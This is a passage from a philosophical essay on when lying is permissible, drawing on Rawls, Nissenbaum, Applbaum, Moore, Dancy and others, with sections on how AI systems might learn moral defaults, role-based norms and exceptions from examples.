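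Some researchers want AI systems to use defaults, and those systems would face this problem too. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) applies Horty's framework to systems that learn by trial and error. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) combines the framework with Dancy's holism and argues that an AI system needs some general anchors, such as the defaults that go with its role, but should track the reasons in each case and not just follow rules.

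A system that learns its defaults from examples also has to distinguish exceptions from evidence that a default is wrong. If it has seen people condemn a thousand lies and then sees them accept one, the accepted lie could be either. Thomason points out that we have good models of learning probabilities, but a default is not a probability, not even a very high one. He doubts that anyone has even the beginnings of a good theory of how a rational agent would learn defaults.

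Väyrynen's account suggests a partial answer: an accepted lie is an exception if it lacks the feature that makes other lies bad. But the learner would first have to identify that feature, and ordinary examples may not reveal it. The seller's lie both weakens trust and denies the buyer a truth she is owed. A learner who saw only lies of this kind could not tell which effect made them wrong, and might not know how to judge a lie that had only one of these effects.

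## The view that each practice sets its own standards

Most of the accounts so far start with a rule or reason against lying and then explain why it does not condemn the Diplomacy player. Another view is that we should judge an act first by the rules and purposes of the practice it belongs to, whether that is a game like Diplomacy, a court, a clinic or a market. We can also ask whether the practice is a good one, but a player does not have to settle that before each move.

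### Justifying a practice and justifying a move

Rawls (1955) used this distinction in *Two Concepts of Rules* to defend utilitarianism against two old objections: that it would let officials punish the innocent, and that it cannot explain why we should keep promises. Suppose a boy asks his father why J went to jail yesterday. His father can say that J robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the boy asks why people put one another in jail at all, his father can say that it protects everyone from crime. A judge looks back at what J did, while a legislator looks ahead to the effects of having prisons. So a utilitarian can say that the good of society justifies punishment as an institution without letting a judge decide J's case on that basis.

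Carritt, a critic of utilitarianism, objected that a utilitarian would hang an innocent man if this would stop a wave of cruel crimes. Rawls asks who would have the authority to do it. He imagines an institution called "telishment", which lets officials convict an innocent man during a crime wave if they think society would benefit. People would not know whether a convict was guilty or whether they might be convicted next. Penalties deter crime much as prices influence shoppers, and telishment would be like a shop where prices changed at random and shoppers learned them only after agreeing to buy. A utilitarian would therefore probably reject the institution, even if hanging one innocent man looked useful on its own.

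The same distinction gives utilitarians an answer to Ross's example of the promise worth 1,000 units of good. The point of promising is to give up the freedom to do whatever seems best later, so that people can plan ahead. The practice allows some excuses, such as that keeping the promise would have had extremely severe consequences, but not the excuse that breaking it was slightly better on the whole. Rawls says we would wonder whether someone who offered that second excuse knew what "I promise" means. He thinks the excuse is ruled out even for a promise that nobody else knows about, such as one a son makes to his dying father. If the practice made an exception for secret promises, people could no longer ask for a kind of promise they often want.

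Rawls thinks philosophers missed the distinction because they took rules to be summaries of past decisions. Someone might decide on several occasions not to tell a dying patient the truth, and then adopt a rule to save time. It still makes sense to ask whether to follow such a rule in a particular case. The rules of baseball are different because they create acts that exist only within the game. A person alone in a field can throw a ball, run and swing a bat, but can't steal a base or strike out. A batter who asked for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole would seem to be joking. He could argue that four strikes would make baseball a better game, but he would then be proposing a change to the rules.

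An attack in Diplomacy also exists only because the rules define it; without them, the player would just be moving a piece of wood across a map. If the rival asks why she attacked, she can point to the rules, and any further complaint is about the game. But her assurance that the fleet would stay in port was a lie, and people can lie outside any game, just as they can throw a ball without playing baseball. The rules of Diplomacy permit the lie without creating it, so the argument about stealing bases does not show that we can judge the lie only by those rules. A raise in poker fits Rawls's account better, because nobody can raise without a poker game.

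The argument also does not show that existing practices are good. *The Varieties of Normativity* quotes Rawls's reply to the charge of conservatism, that he was making "rather a logical point".

### Privacy

Few practices have rules as exact as baseball's, but people still know roughly what to expect in a clinic or a bank. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, bases a theory of privacy on the norms of such contexts, building on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that there are distinct "spheres of justice". She describes a flow of information by its subject, its sender, its recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes from one person to another. Suppose a specialist diagnoses a woman with depression:

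| Element | Specialist tells her doctor | Specialist tells her employer | She tells her employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The patient | The patient | The patient |
| Sender | The specialist | The specialist | The patient |
| Recipient | Her doctor | Her employer | Her employer |
| Type | A diagnosis | A diagnosis | A diagnosis |
| Terms | In confidence, for treatment | Without her knowledge | By her own choice, to arrange shorter hours |
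| Usual verdict | Appropriate | A breach of privacy | Appropriate |

A patient's doctor needs her diagnosis to treat her, while her employer might use it to pass her over for promotion. But she may have good reasons to tell her employer herself, so no fixed penalty for disclosing a diagnosis to an employer would give the right result in both cases. Nissenbaum (2010) argues in *Privacy in Context* that people mainly want personal information to flow appropriately, and she denies that privacy is a right to control or restrict it.

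Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argues that asking for consent is not enough, because people dealing with a website cannot understand everything relevant to their choice when they make it, even if the privacy policy is clear. She concludes that we need norms for each context that limit what data a website may collect and who it may share the data with. Diplomacy players can give better consent, because they know what sort of lies to expect and the worst that can happen is that they lose.

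A theory based on existing norms may seem to approve of bad ones. If employers routinely received their workers' diagnoses, people would come to expect it, but that would not make it right. One can judge such a norm by asking Rawls's question about the practice as a whole. Patients who knew their employers would hear everything would tell their doctors less and probably get worse treatment.

### Business as poker

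Albert Carr's *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?*, published in the Harvard Business Review in 1968, applied the ethics of games to business. In a passage reprinted in *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*, he wrote that nobody expects people to play poker by the principles they hear in church. He thought that most business bluffing, like bluffing in poker, does not reflect on the bluffer's morality. A course outline, *Albert Carr "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?"*, lists among the argument's factual claims that people in business cannot survive or succeed without breaking ordinary moral rules. The outline adds that survival and success are very different. This matters because a business owner who would go bankrupt by being honest has a better excuse for dishonesty than one who would only earn less.

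The comparison with games works best when everyone knows the conventions. The Theology of Work Project gives the example of not-guilty pleas. Everyone in court knows that a guilty defendant may enter one, so it is hard to say that he has wrongly deceived anybody. But the woman buying the car with the failing gearbox has not agreed to any such convention. She may need a car to get to work, and nobody has told her that the dealer thinks he is playing poker. Koehn (1997), in *Business and Game-Playing*, calls the analogy false.

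Expecting to be deceived is different from consenting to it, as Applbaum (2000) argues in *Ethics for Adversaries*. Carr could therefore do little to defend car dealers by saying that every adult knows they exaggerate. One of Applbaum's examples is a campaign strategist who smears an opponent. Voters may expect political lies, and the rules of politics may permit them, but neither fact justifies much. The voters' consent would justify much more, but they have not given it. Similarly, someone who walks home through a rough district may expect a mugging without consenting to one.

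### What a role can permit

Applbaum is mainly interested in professionals, such as lawyers and lobbyists, whose work involves acting against other people. He imagines a country called Badland, where everyone cheats for personal gain and one inhabitant talks another into buying a worthless painting. In neighbouring Roland, people do the same things to one another, but always on behalf of a client. The woman who sells the worthless painting there thinks she has a duty to its owner to get the best price, and the people of Roland pride themselves on their virtue. The buyer is no better off than he would be in Badland. The seller's promise to serve her client doesn't justify the sale either, because a promise to wrong somebody has no moral force, whether the promise is to kill or to lie for a client.

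Defenders of such roles often redescribe the act, saying that a lawyer is advocating rather than lying, much as a baseball player is stealing a base rather than just running. In *Are Lawyers Liars?*, Applbaum (1998) answers that the old description is still true. A runner who kicks a fielder while stealing a base has still kicked someone. Applbaum notes that the American Bar Association's model rules prohibit dishonesty, but that under a comment on the rules, negotiators' statements about what settlement they would accept do not ordinarily count as statements of material fact. He asks why, in that case, anyone bothers to make them.

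Applbaum concludes that institutions and roles ordinarily cannot make an otherwise wrong act permissible. Louis XVI appointed Charles-Henri Sanson executioner of Paris, and during the Revolution Sanson executed the king and then members of each defeated faction in turn. Applbaum uses Sanson's career to show that performing a role faithfully does not settle whether anyone should perform it.

According to the online journal Jotwell, the first generation of philosophers of legal ethics tended to agree with Applbaum that lawyers must justify what they do in ordinary moral terms. Legal scholars have since moved some way from this position. Luban and Wendel (2017) describe a second wave that turned from moral to political philosophy and to the lawyer's role in a pluralist democracy. Even if that role gives lawyers some special permissions, it is hard to see how the same argument could apply to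 car dealers.

Applbaum thinks that the rules of a game can sometimes permit deception, and that the most promising argument for this is fair play. The principle of fair play is usually used to argue that people who willingly benefit from a cooperative scheme have a duty to do their share. Applbaum uses it to justify permissions instead. In Diplomacy, the argument might be that a rival who enjoys the game, and would have lied himself when it suited him, cannot fairly object to another player's lie. The car buyer gets no comparable benefit from the dealer's freedom to lie. Applbaum also accepts that creating false beliefs in play, without influencing anyone's will, is not presumptively wrong. But the lie about the fleet is meant to change what the rival decides, so justifying it probably requires the fair play argument.

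Rawls's essay and Applbaum's book also use different tests for a practice. In Rawls's essay, a utilitarian asks whether the practice benefits society. Applbaum asks whether each person who bears its costs could reasonably accept it. He admits that if simple consequentialism is true, there is no deep objection to a profession whose benefits match its harms. If a car market full of lies made cars cheaper overall, a utilitarian might have to accept it. Applbaum would want a justification we could offer to the woman with the broken gearbox.

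These criticisms suggest four conditions that a practice must meet before it can permit deception. The people deceived must know that the practice allows deception, which rules out lying to the newcomer at the Diplomacy board. They must have agreed to take part and had a reasonable chance to refuse. The permission must have limits, so that a player may lie about her fleet but not about why she needs to borrow money during a break. Finally, the practice must be justifiable to outsiders. Builders who secretly agree to submit false bids for a town's contracts all know and accept the rules of their scheme, but they can't justify it to the town, which pays too much as a result.

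None of this does much to explain why one may lie to the killer at the door, who has not agreed to let anyone lie to him. One could treat truthfulness as a practice, like promising, that excuses a lie when an honest answer would have had extremely severe consequences. But the practice presumably allows this excuse because a life matters more than an honest answer, so the practice doesn't seem to be what justifies the lie.

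### Roles and norms for AI systems

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) apply similar ideas to AI in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They start from the fact that people behave differently with friends, with family and at the office. An AI system for writing comedy may swear, but one that teaches in a kindergarten should not. They argue that trying to please too many audiences with a single standard would please none of them, and they would prefer many different systems that communities of users can adapt.

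Their theory uses norms to explain what is appropriate among strangers. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent. Behaviour is a norm when people throughout a large group conventionally encourage it or discourage the alternative. Norms can be explicit, such as laws, or implicit, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. Nobody can state the implicit ones precisely.

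Leibo and colleagues contrast this view with much alignment research, which tries to make AI systems follow human values. They think this research tends to assume a hidden objective that everyone shares, whereas societies hold together despite deep disagreement because they have norms and institutions for resolving conflicts. They also think AI systems now understand ordinary expectations better than researchers once feared. In 2016, researchers worried about how to get a cleaning robot to throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones. A language model can already make this distinction, and a user can tell it to behave as a human janitor would. Leibo and colleagues liken its mistakes to forgetting which role one is meant to play. But a system could identify what a good janitor would do and still do something else, so this ability solves only part of the problem.

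They accept that appropriate behaviour can be morally bad, and mention that people once considered slavery appropriate. The sale raises the same difficulty, because if car dealers everywhere lied about gearboxes and admired each other for it, a system that learned what was appropriate from them would learn to lie. Letting users adapt the system would not solve this if the users were the dealers, because the buyers would have no say.

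Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, have a better answer to this problem. They argue that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, and that all the relevant stakeholders should negotiate and agree on those standards. They reject the more common view that it should maximise the satisfaction of people's preferences. When many people are involved, that view usually tells the system to maximise a weighted sum:

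U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

where Uᵢ(x) measures how much person *i* prefers the outcome *x*, and wᵢ is the weight that person receives. With equal weights, the sum favours a lie about a gearbox whenever the dealer gains more than the buyer loses. Buyers would hardly agree to a standard that allowed this.

Tan and colleagues think that developers already train systems on standards for particular roles, although the developers call it learning preferences. The people who rate an AI system's answers are usually judging them by criteria such as harmlessness or how well they follow instructions, not choosing what they would want for themselves. A system that learns to predict these ratings can be a reasonable guide in the context where people gave them, but is unlikely to work as well in others.

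General-purpose assistants work in many contexts, so Tan and colleagues propose that they follow the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant doesn't assume that it knows what someone wants, and it leaves hard choices to the person who has to make them. It also respects the values of other people, and might refuse a request to harm them. This would prevent it from serving a client as the people of Roland do. But people will still disagree about some cases, such as whether a good assistant negotiating to buy a car would misstate the most its client would pay in order to save him money.

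An assistant's role does not always determine which practice it is taking part in. A user might ask it for a message assuring a rival in the game Diplomacy that a fleet will stay in port, and then for one assuring a buyer that a gearbox is sound. Its role and the user are the same both times, so the assistant can distinguish the requests only by considering who will read each message and whether that person has agreed to play.

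## Whether it matters if a lie's badness is outweighed or reversed

Most of the accounts so far permit the lie about the fleet, but they differ on whether the reason against lying is outweighed, disabled or reversed in that case. This difference may not matter if it never changes the verdict. Philosophers have debated a similar question in the theory of value, which concerns how good or bad states of affairs are. One of their standard examples is pleasure in another person's pain.

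### Pleasure in another's pain

Suppose John believes that Mary is in pain, and this pleases him. Pleasure is usually good, yet John's pleasure seems to make matters worse. Heathwood (2013) points out in *Organic Unities* that if we simply add up the values of the parts, then once Mary is suffering, it would be better for someone to enjoy it than for nobody to.

G. E. Moore avoided this result with his principle of organic unities, introduced in *Principia Ethica* (1903). It allows the value of a whole to differ from the sum of the values its parts would have on their own. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* (Zimmerman 2015) illustrates the principle with invented numbers. John's being pleased is worth +5, but his being pleased at Mary's pain has an additional value of −15, which belongs to the combination and not to any part. The total is 5 − 15 = −10. The sum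 leaves out Mary's pain because John might be wrong that she is in pain. Moore wrote in *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*, that cruelty is equally odious when the pain is imaginary.

Moore also thought that pleasure has at most a slight value by itself, so +5 is probably too high. But pleasure must keep whatever value it has, because he held that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its intrinsic properties, those it has apart from its relations to other things. To find this value, he imagined a universe containing only that thing and asked whether that universe would be good. John's pleasure could be intrinsically just like a pleasure he takes in someone's happiness, and Moore would then have to call both equally good.

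Christine Korsgaard thinks this conflates two distinctions, which she separates in *Two Distinctions in Goodness* (1983). The first is between things that have final value, which are good for their own sake, and things that are good only as a means. The second is between things that have their value in themselves and things that get it from some other source. Something can therefore be good for its own sake but only under certain conditions, which philosophers call conditional value. Kant thought happiness, for example, is good only when the happy person has a good will. Similarly, John's pleasure may not be good at all, because of what he is pleased about.

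Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, also argues that a thing's value can change with its context, on the grounds that values and reasons are essentially linked. In John's case, for example, if nobody has any reason to welcome his pleasure, it is unclear what its goodness would amount to.

### The same total either way

Hurka (1998), in *Two Kinds of Organic Unity*, shows that the two views can always agree about the overall value of a state of affairs. Suppose that two things have the values *a* and *b* on their own, and that combining them makes a further difference of *c*. On Moore's view, the total is

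a + b + c

On the conditional view, the first thing's own value changes to a + c when it is combined with the second, so the total is

(a + c) + b

which is the same. Whatever Moore adds to the whole, his opponents can add to one of the parts. In John's case, they can say that his pleasure is worth −10.

The same arithmetic works for acts, if we can score them in this way. In the example in which lying scored −5 in the sale and +2 in the game, there are at least three ways to reach the second score:

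| Reading | Lying itself | Lying and playing combined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's | −5 | +7 | +2 |
| Conditional, with lying reversed | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Conditional, with lying disabled | 0 | +2 | +2 |

Moore's reading and Ross's view both leave the −5 in place, but on Ross's view other reasons outweigh it. When the householder lies to the killer, saving a life is good in itself, and would be just as good if she did so without lying. The +7, by contrast, arises only when someone lies in a game. Roderick Chisholm, whose terms Zimmerman adopts, called what happens in the game defeat, and distinguished it from one part of a whole outweighing another.

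Sometimes it doesn't seem to matter which interpretation we choose. Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, gives the example of John Stuart Mill's view that reading poetry adds value to a life only if the reader enjoys it. We could say that the reading becomes valuable when she enjoys it, or that the reading itself still has no value but its combination with enjoyment does. Hurka sees no significant difference between these claims.

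Brown nevertheless prefers Moore's reading. In *Two Kinds of Holism about Values* (2007), he argues that we cannot accept both that a thing's value never varies and that the value of a whole is always the sum of the values of its parts. Moore rejects the second claim and Dancy the first. Brown gives two reasons for siding with Moore, both compatible with Hurka's result because neither requires the totals to differ. The first is that Moore's view is simpler. If we already know the value of John's pleasure by itself and the value of the whole situation, we don't need another value for the pleasure as part of that situation. The second is that Moore's view preserves a necessary connection between values and reasons. But Dancy also accepts such a connection and uses it to argue for the opposite conclusion, so this second reason is unlikely to settle the matter quickly.

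Fletcher (2010), in *Brown and Moore's Value Invariabilism vs Dancy's Variabilism*, replies to the argument that Moore's view is simpler than Dancy's. Suppose a man enjoys believing that a colleague admires him. We might score the situation at +20 if the colleague does admire him, +3 if the colleague is indifferent, and −10 if the colleague loathes him. Dancy needs a different value for the man's pleasure in each case. Moore needs only one value for the pleasure, but he has to evaluate three combinations, so his view is no simpler. Fletcher adds that Moore's view can distort what we are judging. When we learn that a man who went to prison was innocent, we seem to change our minds about his punishment rather than start evaluating something else.

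The conditional view has its own difficulty, which Brown raised and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism/Holism about Value* repeats. When someone takes pleasure in another person's pain, it is unclear why we should say that the pleasure is bad, and not that the pain is even worse because someone enjoys it. In John's case there is a good answer, because Mary's pain may not exist, and an imaginary pain can't get worse. The question is harder to answer for Diplomacy, because one could leave lying at −5 and say that playing the game is worth 7 more when the players lie.

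### Whether the condition belongs to what we value

Olson (2004), in *Intrinsicalism and Conditionalism about Final Value*, gives three arguments for the conditional view, all of which assume that a thing's final value is closely tied to the attitudes we should have towards it. The first is that Moore attributes the badness to the wrong thing. John's pleasure seems to be what is bad, but Moore has to say it is the combination of the pleasure and its object. The second is that Moore's view leads to "evaluative schizophrenia", since we would have to be glad that John is pleased and also deplore his being pleased at Mary's pain. The third is that the conditional view is more economical, presumably because it doesn't need a separate value for the whole. After Fletcher's reply to Brown, neither view looks more economical than the other, but the second argument is strong, because few people could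 find anything to celebrate in John's pleasure.

Zimmerman agrees that there is nothing to celebrate, but he concludes instead that the bare fact that John is pleased is too incomplete to have any value, even zero. Only a fuller fact, such as that John is pleased at Mary's pain, is good or bad. If lying is similar, the bare fact that someone lied has no value either, so the game would have no −5 to outweigh or reverse.

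Miles Tucker's *From an Axiological Standpoint* makes the most direct criticism of conditional value (he is not the Tucker who gives reasons default weights). He argues that if final value is the value something has as an end, it is the same as Moore's intrinsic value. An end is something we can aim to bring about, so only states of affairs can be ends. Suppose a friendship between Linus and Sally is good only if it makes them happy. Then the wider state of affairs, in which they are friends and their friendship makes them happy, is good unconditionally. Counting both the friendship and the wider state as good would count the same value twice. Miles Tucker thinks we should choose the wider state, because we need nothing further to explain why it is good.

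One can take the same step with lies. Someone with a conditional view might say that lying is worth +2 if the players have agreed to it. Miles Tucker could answer that +2 is the value of lying to a player who has agreed to it, whatever else is true. Crisp and Raz made a similar move when they put a reason's conditions into the reason itself, and one can resist it in a similar way. Linus values Sally's friendship, and might be puzzled to hear that he really values a state of affairs that includes her friendship. But the two descriptions give the lie the same score, and anyone who uses either has to find out whether the players agreed.

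### Regret and alternatives

Hurka's result means that we can't tell Moore's reading from the conditional one by asking people to choose between complete options, because each option can have the same total value on both readings. But how we should feel can still depend on the reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) describes Moore's view that it can be better for a vicious person to be punished than to escape punishment. Suppose his vice is worth −10 and his pain −4, but their combination adds +6 because justice is done. The total is −8, which is better than −10. On Moore's reading, the pain is still bad. On the conditional reading, the pain is worth −4 + 6 = +2, so we should simply be glad about it. The entry favours Moore here, since it seems better to feel some sorrow at the pain as well as satisfaction that justice is being done.

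With John, however, Moore's reading recommended the wrong feelings. This suggests that neither reading is right about every case, and Hurka likewise thinks that each sometimes expresses a view better than the other. Perhaps the same is true of lies. Diplomacy players don't usually apologise for their lies, which suggests that the game disables or reverses the reason against lying. By contrast, the householder seemed to owe an explanation to the neighbour she lied to, so the reason against lying to him seems to remain.

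Regret is not a very reliable guide, though. Someone with a strict upbringing may feel guilty about a harmless bluff, and someone else may feel no regret about a lie whose badness was only outweighed. A player who deceives a close friend in a board game may also feel bad only because her friend is upset, and an honest move might have upset him just as easily.

A more useful question may be whether a person should look for a way to avoid the lie. Suppose the householder could protect the victim just as well by keeping the door shut. If the lie is worth −5 and saving the life +50, lying scores 45 and keeping the door shut scores 50, so she should keep it shut. But if the killer's purpose disables the reason against lying to him, both options score 50 and she may do either. Anyone who thinks she should lie only as a last resort treats the lie's badness as outweighed.

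In Diplomacy, a player can often take a province with a silent feint instead of a lie. If the pleasure of winning merely outweighed the badness of lying, she ought to use the feint whenever it would work equally well. Hardly any players think so, which is evidence against the view that the lie's badness is outweighed in the game. It is not evidence against Moore's reading, on which the +7 arises only if she lies. With the feint, she would avoid the −5 but also lose the +7, so she would score 0 instead of 2, not counting the province, which she wins either way. The conditional reading with lying reversed gives the same result.

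### When the case changes slightly

Both accounts can condemn a lie told after the game ends. Suppose the player tells her rival over a drink that she has lost her wallet, so that he will pay. On Moore's reading, the −5 remains and there is no longer a game to add the +7. On the conditional reading, lying is no longer worth +2, because the condition for that value no longer holds. Both accounts can also condemn a lie to a player who never agreed to the deception, provided that the +7 or the +2 depends on his agreement and not just on his sitting at the board.

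They still reach these verdicts differently. Someone who thinks lying is always worth −5 can start from that value in an unfamiliar setting and only has to look for whatever might make up for it. Someone who thinks the value of lying varies has to find out what it is in the new setting. Dancy could get much the same starting point by treating the fact that an act is a lie as a default reason against it.

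The readings do make different predictions if each follows a simple rule. Suppose a player tells her rival three separate lies in one evening. A simple version of Moore's reading might deduct 5 for each lie and add 7 once, because bluffing makes the evening more fun. A simple version of the conditional reading might award 2 for each lie:

| Lies told in the game | −5 for each lie, and +7 once if there are any | +2 for each lie |
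|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2 | +2 |
| 3 | −8 | +6 |

The two rules agree about honest players and about players who tell one lie, but disagree about whether the third player did anything wrong. A defender of Moore's reading can restore the agreement by adding 7 for every lie. Moore's own example needs a similar adjustment, because he thought that cruelty gets worse as the cruel person's delight increases. If John's delight doubles, so that his pleasure is worth +10, the −15 for the combination has to change too, or the total will improve from −10 to −5. Changing it to −30 lowers the total to −20, which fits Moore's view. But the principle of organic unities doesn't require −30, and we have to know that the situation is worse before we can choose the number.

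Brown argues that the value of a part has practical importance only if the part can exist on its own. A painter who thinks one part of a bad painting is good, for example, may have a reason to cut out that part and keep it. But a lie is always told in some setting, so on Brown's view, what lying is worth in itself should make no practical difference as long as we know the value of each complete act.

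People who train an AI system can't give it the value of each complete act, so it has to score new cases using what it learned from a limited number of examples. Suppose the examples include many sales and many games, each with one lie or none. One system might learn to deduct 5 for every lie and add 7 once if the lying happens in a game. Another might learn to deduct 5 for every lie in a sale and add 2 for every lie in a game. Both would match all the examples. But if a Diplomacy player asked for help with a letter containing three lies, the first system would score the letter at −8 and the second at +6, so one might refuse to write it and the other agree.

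If the people who label the examples give only verdicts, not scores, even more rules will fit, because any positive score for a single lie in a game would match their approval. Checking whether the system apologises for a lie would not help much either. The system could learn when people usually apologise without using that information to score lies, so an apology may not show whether the lie lowered the score.

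Developers can learn more by testing cases where plausible rules give different results, such as the letter with three lies, the lie about the wallet after the game, and the lie to a player who never agreed. The letter would distinguish the two rules above. But some other pair of rules will give the same results in all three cases and different results in a fourth, such as a lie in a game of Diplomacy that the players have bet money on.

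## Whether the exceptions can be written down or must be learned

Nobody teaches a child every exception to the rule against lying. After a few card games and scoldings, most children can tell that they may bluff in a game they have never played but may not lie about a broken window. Some philosophers think this ability shows that the exceptions follow a pattern that someone could in principle write down. Others think that people learn to recognise the exceptions, and that no description would capture what they have learned.

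### The pattern argument

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000) begin *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* with an example of how new facts change our verdicts. We hear that someone broke a promise and judge that she acted wrongly. We then learn that she had to break it to save a life, so we decide that she acted rightly. Finally we learn that many more people died because she broke it, and we return to our first verdict. We can describe each of these facts without moral words.

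Their case against particularism runs roughly as follows:

1. People learn the words "right" and "wrong" from a finite number of examples.
2. They go on to apply these words to new cases, and others understand them.
3. This would be impossible if right acts had nothing in common that we could describe in non-moral terms.
4. So right acts share a pattern of this kind.

Supervenience alone does not establish this result, since the connection it guarantees might be an endless list of fully described acts, which nobody could have learned. The pattern may still be complicated, and could include the conditions under which lying does not count against an act, so the argument is compatible with holism.

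A particularist can reject the third step by drawing on John McDowell's argument that some moral concepts are "shapeless". Anyone who has the concept of cruelty, for example, can see what cruel acts have in common, namely that they are cruel. But to someone without the concept, a list of cruel acts might look random, and no description in other terms would tell them how to continue it. On this view, a child who learns about lying learns to see dishonesty and doesn't need a formula for it.

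The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two versions of this claim. The weaker one is that the meaning of "cruel" does not contain a non-moral description of cruel acts. Someone who knew which acts were cruel might still discover such a description, much as chemists discovered what samples of water have in common. The stronger version is that no such description exists. Only the stronger version answers the pattern argument, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish it just by thinking about the concept.

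McDowell also describes a virtuous person as someone who sees what a situation requires without applying universal principles. This probably matches experience, but McKeever and Ridge point out that people also just "see" that a sentence is ungrammatical, even if grammar follows rules they cannot state. The householder also has to judge her lie before she tells it, so what she has learned must apply to acts she is only considering. This makes it less like eyesight than the comparison suggests.

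### A wise person in a new situation

McKeever and Ridge have their own two-stage argument for principles, which starts from what people can know. In the first stage, they point out that we can justifiably reach moral conclusions from limited information. Someone who hears that a dealer lied about a gearbox can conclude that he did wrong without first checking whether the buyer was planning a murder. McKeever and Ridge think this is possible only if there are true principles that hold other things being equal, such as "lying is wrong".

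The second stage concerns a person of practical wisdom, who can judge correctly in new circumstances if she has all the facts. She could not do this, they argue, if she had to check an unlimited number of possible reasons or of facts that might cancel them. So there must be fairly few of both, and a complete list of them would provide principles without exceptions.

Schroeder finds neither stage convincing. Someone who has seen a hundred swans, all white, may be justified in concluding that all swans are white, but it is far from clear that her conclusion depends on a true principle linking the colour of those hundred swans to the colour of the rest. Against the second stage, he notes that McKeever and Ridge themselves allow that anything can be evidence for anything, and that just about anything can undermine that evidence. People still know things, so knowledge is possible without a short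 checklist.

Schroeder also doubts that a particularist has to believe in such ambitious practical wisdom, since one can think that people have moral knowledge without thinking that anyone could judge every completely new case. He admits that fiction helps McKeever and Ridge here, presumably because readers judge what characters do in circumstances that no real person has faced. But people can learn to handle a wide range of situations and still go wrong in a very strange one. His objections show that our ability to judge well does not prove that the list of reasons is short, but they do not show that the list is endless.

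### How the reasons combine

Even with a complete list of the reasons for and against an act, we could not judge it without some way of combining them. Particularists such as Dancy hold that reasons vary with context and that no finite formula describes how they combine. Berker argues that a person who accepts both claims can no longer explain what a reason is.

He compares reasons to gravity. In Newton's theory, the pull of one particle on another depends only on their masses and positions, and the total force on a particle is the sum of the pulls on it. Suppose instead that any pull could vanish or reverse when other particles were nearby, and that no formula could express how the pulls combined. It would then be unclear what it meant to say that one particle pulled another. We could not find out by removing the other particles, because that might change the pull, and the pull might make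 no regular difference to the total.

A reason is usually explained as something that "counts in favour" of an act. Berker uses simple formulas to show that this explanation makes sense only if reasons combine in certain ways. Let r₁ and r₂ be the weights of two reasons, here −5 for the householder's lie and +50 for the life it saves, as before. The table compares the total with what it would be if the lie had no weight.

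| Rule for the total | Lie weighs −5 | Lie weighs 0 | Effect of the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ + r₂ | 45 | 50 | Lowers the total |
| r₁³ + r₂ | −75 | 50 | Lowers the total |
| r₁² + r₂ | 75 | 50 | Raises the total |
| r₁ × r₂ | −250 | 0 | Lowers it here, but would raise it if r₂ were negative |

Under the third rule, a supposed reason against lying strengthens the case for lying. Berker concludes that the combining rule must be at least "quasi-additive", meaning that a reason for an act always helps its case and a reason against it always hurts. Most possible rules are not quasi-additive. Particularists therefore have to know that the rule is quasi-additive while insisting that nobody can write it down. Berker compares this to claiming that no finite formula gives the digits of some endless decimal, but also that a 1 never directly follows a 0 in it.

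Lechler (2012), in *Do Particularists Have a Coherent Notion of a Reason for Action?*, replies that a reason could always count against an act even if there is no formula for the verdicts. Suppose that in some situations we add up the reasons, while in others we first double the weight of every reason against the act, and that no finite description separates the two kinds of situation. A lie with a weight of 5 then takes either 5 or 10 off the total, so it always counts against the act. Lechler adds that a particularist could have evidence for quasi-additivity if reasons have behaved that way in every case she has considered so far.

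Dancy seems to reject quasi-additivity. He compares reasons to rats, because two that are supposed to be on the same side may turn on each other. Lechler gives a better example. You are put off going to a bar because the band there is bad, and then you learn that it plays folk music, which you don't much like either. But bad playing bothers you less in folk music, so you now mind going less than before. According to Lechler, the fact that the band plays folk music is a reason against going, but it also weakens the other reason, the bad playing. If we keep these two roles apart, the folk music still counts against going.

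This seems a good answer to the objection that particularists cannot say what a reason is. It requires them to trust one generalisation about how reasons behave, though not one that would tell anybody whether to lie. Berker suggests that they might do better to stop talking about separate reasons and say that the whole situation determines the verdict. That would fit the spirit of their view, but they would lose the argument from holism, because it is about reasons.

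### Networks that learn cases of killing and letting die

When Jackson, Pettit and Smith asked how anyone could learn right from wrong without principles, Dancy suggested looking at artificial neural networks. These learn from examples by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units. The adjustments follow mathematical rules, but nobody has to give the network a moral rule.

The simulations in Guarini's *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (2006) suggested that a neural network might classify a fair variety of cases without principles, but that revising a verdict already reached (reclassification) was more of a problem.

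Guarini later developed a network called the Moral Case Classifier. *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini, 2013) gives examples of its cases, in which Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die. The network should label a case −1 (impermissible) if Jill kills Jack to make money, but 1 (permissible) if she kills him in self-defence and saves many innocent lives. It has 24 internal units and reads a case one phrase at a time, using another 24 units to store its earlier results. In one set of simulations, Guarini used 59 cases for training and 267 for testing.

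Guarini either gave the network the right answer only at the end of each case or trained it to give a verdict as each phrase arrived. The second method was always faster and sometimes worked when the first failed. It resembles the way we change our minds about the broken promise as we hear more of the story. But it also requires the trainer to supply verdicts on incomplete descriptions, such as "Jill kills Jack". Such verdicts are close to default principles, so the network may have had more help than Dancy's suggestion allows.

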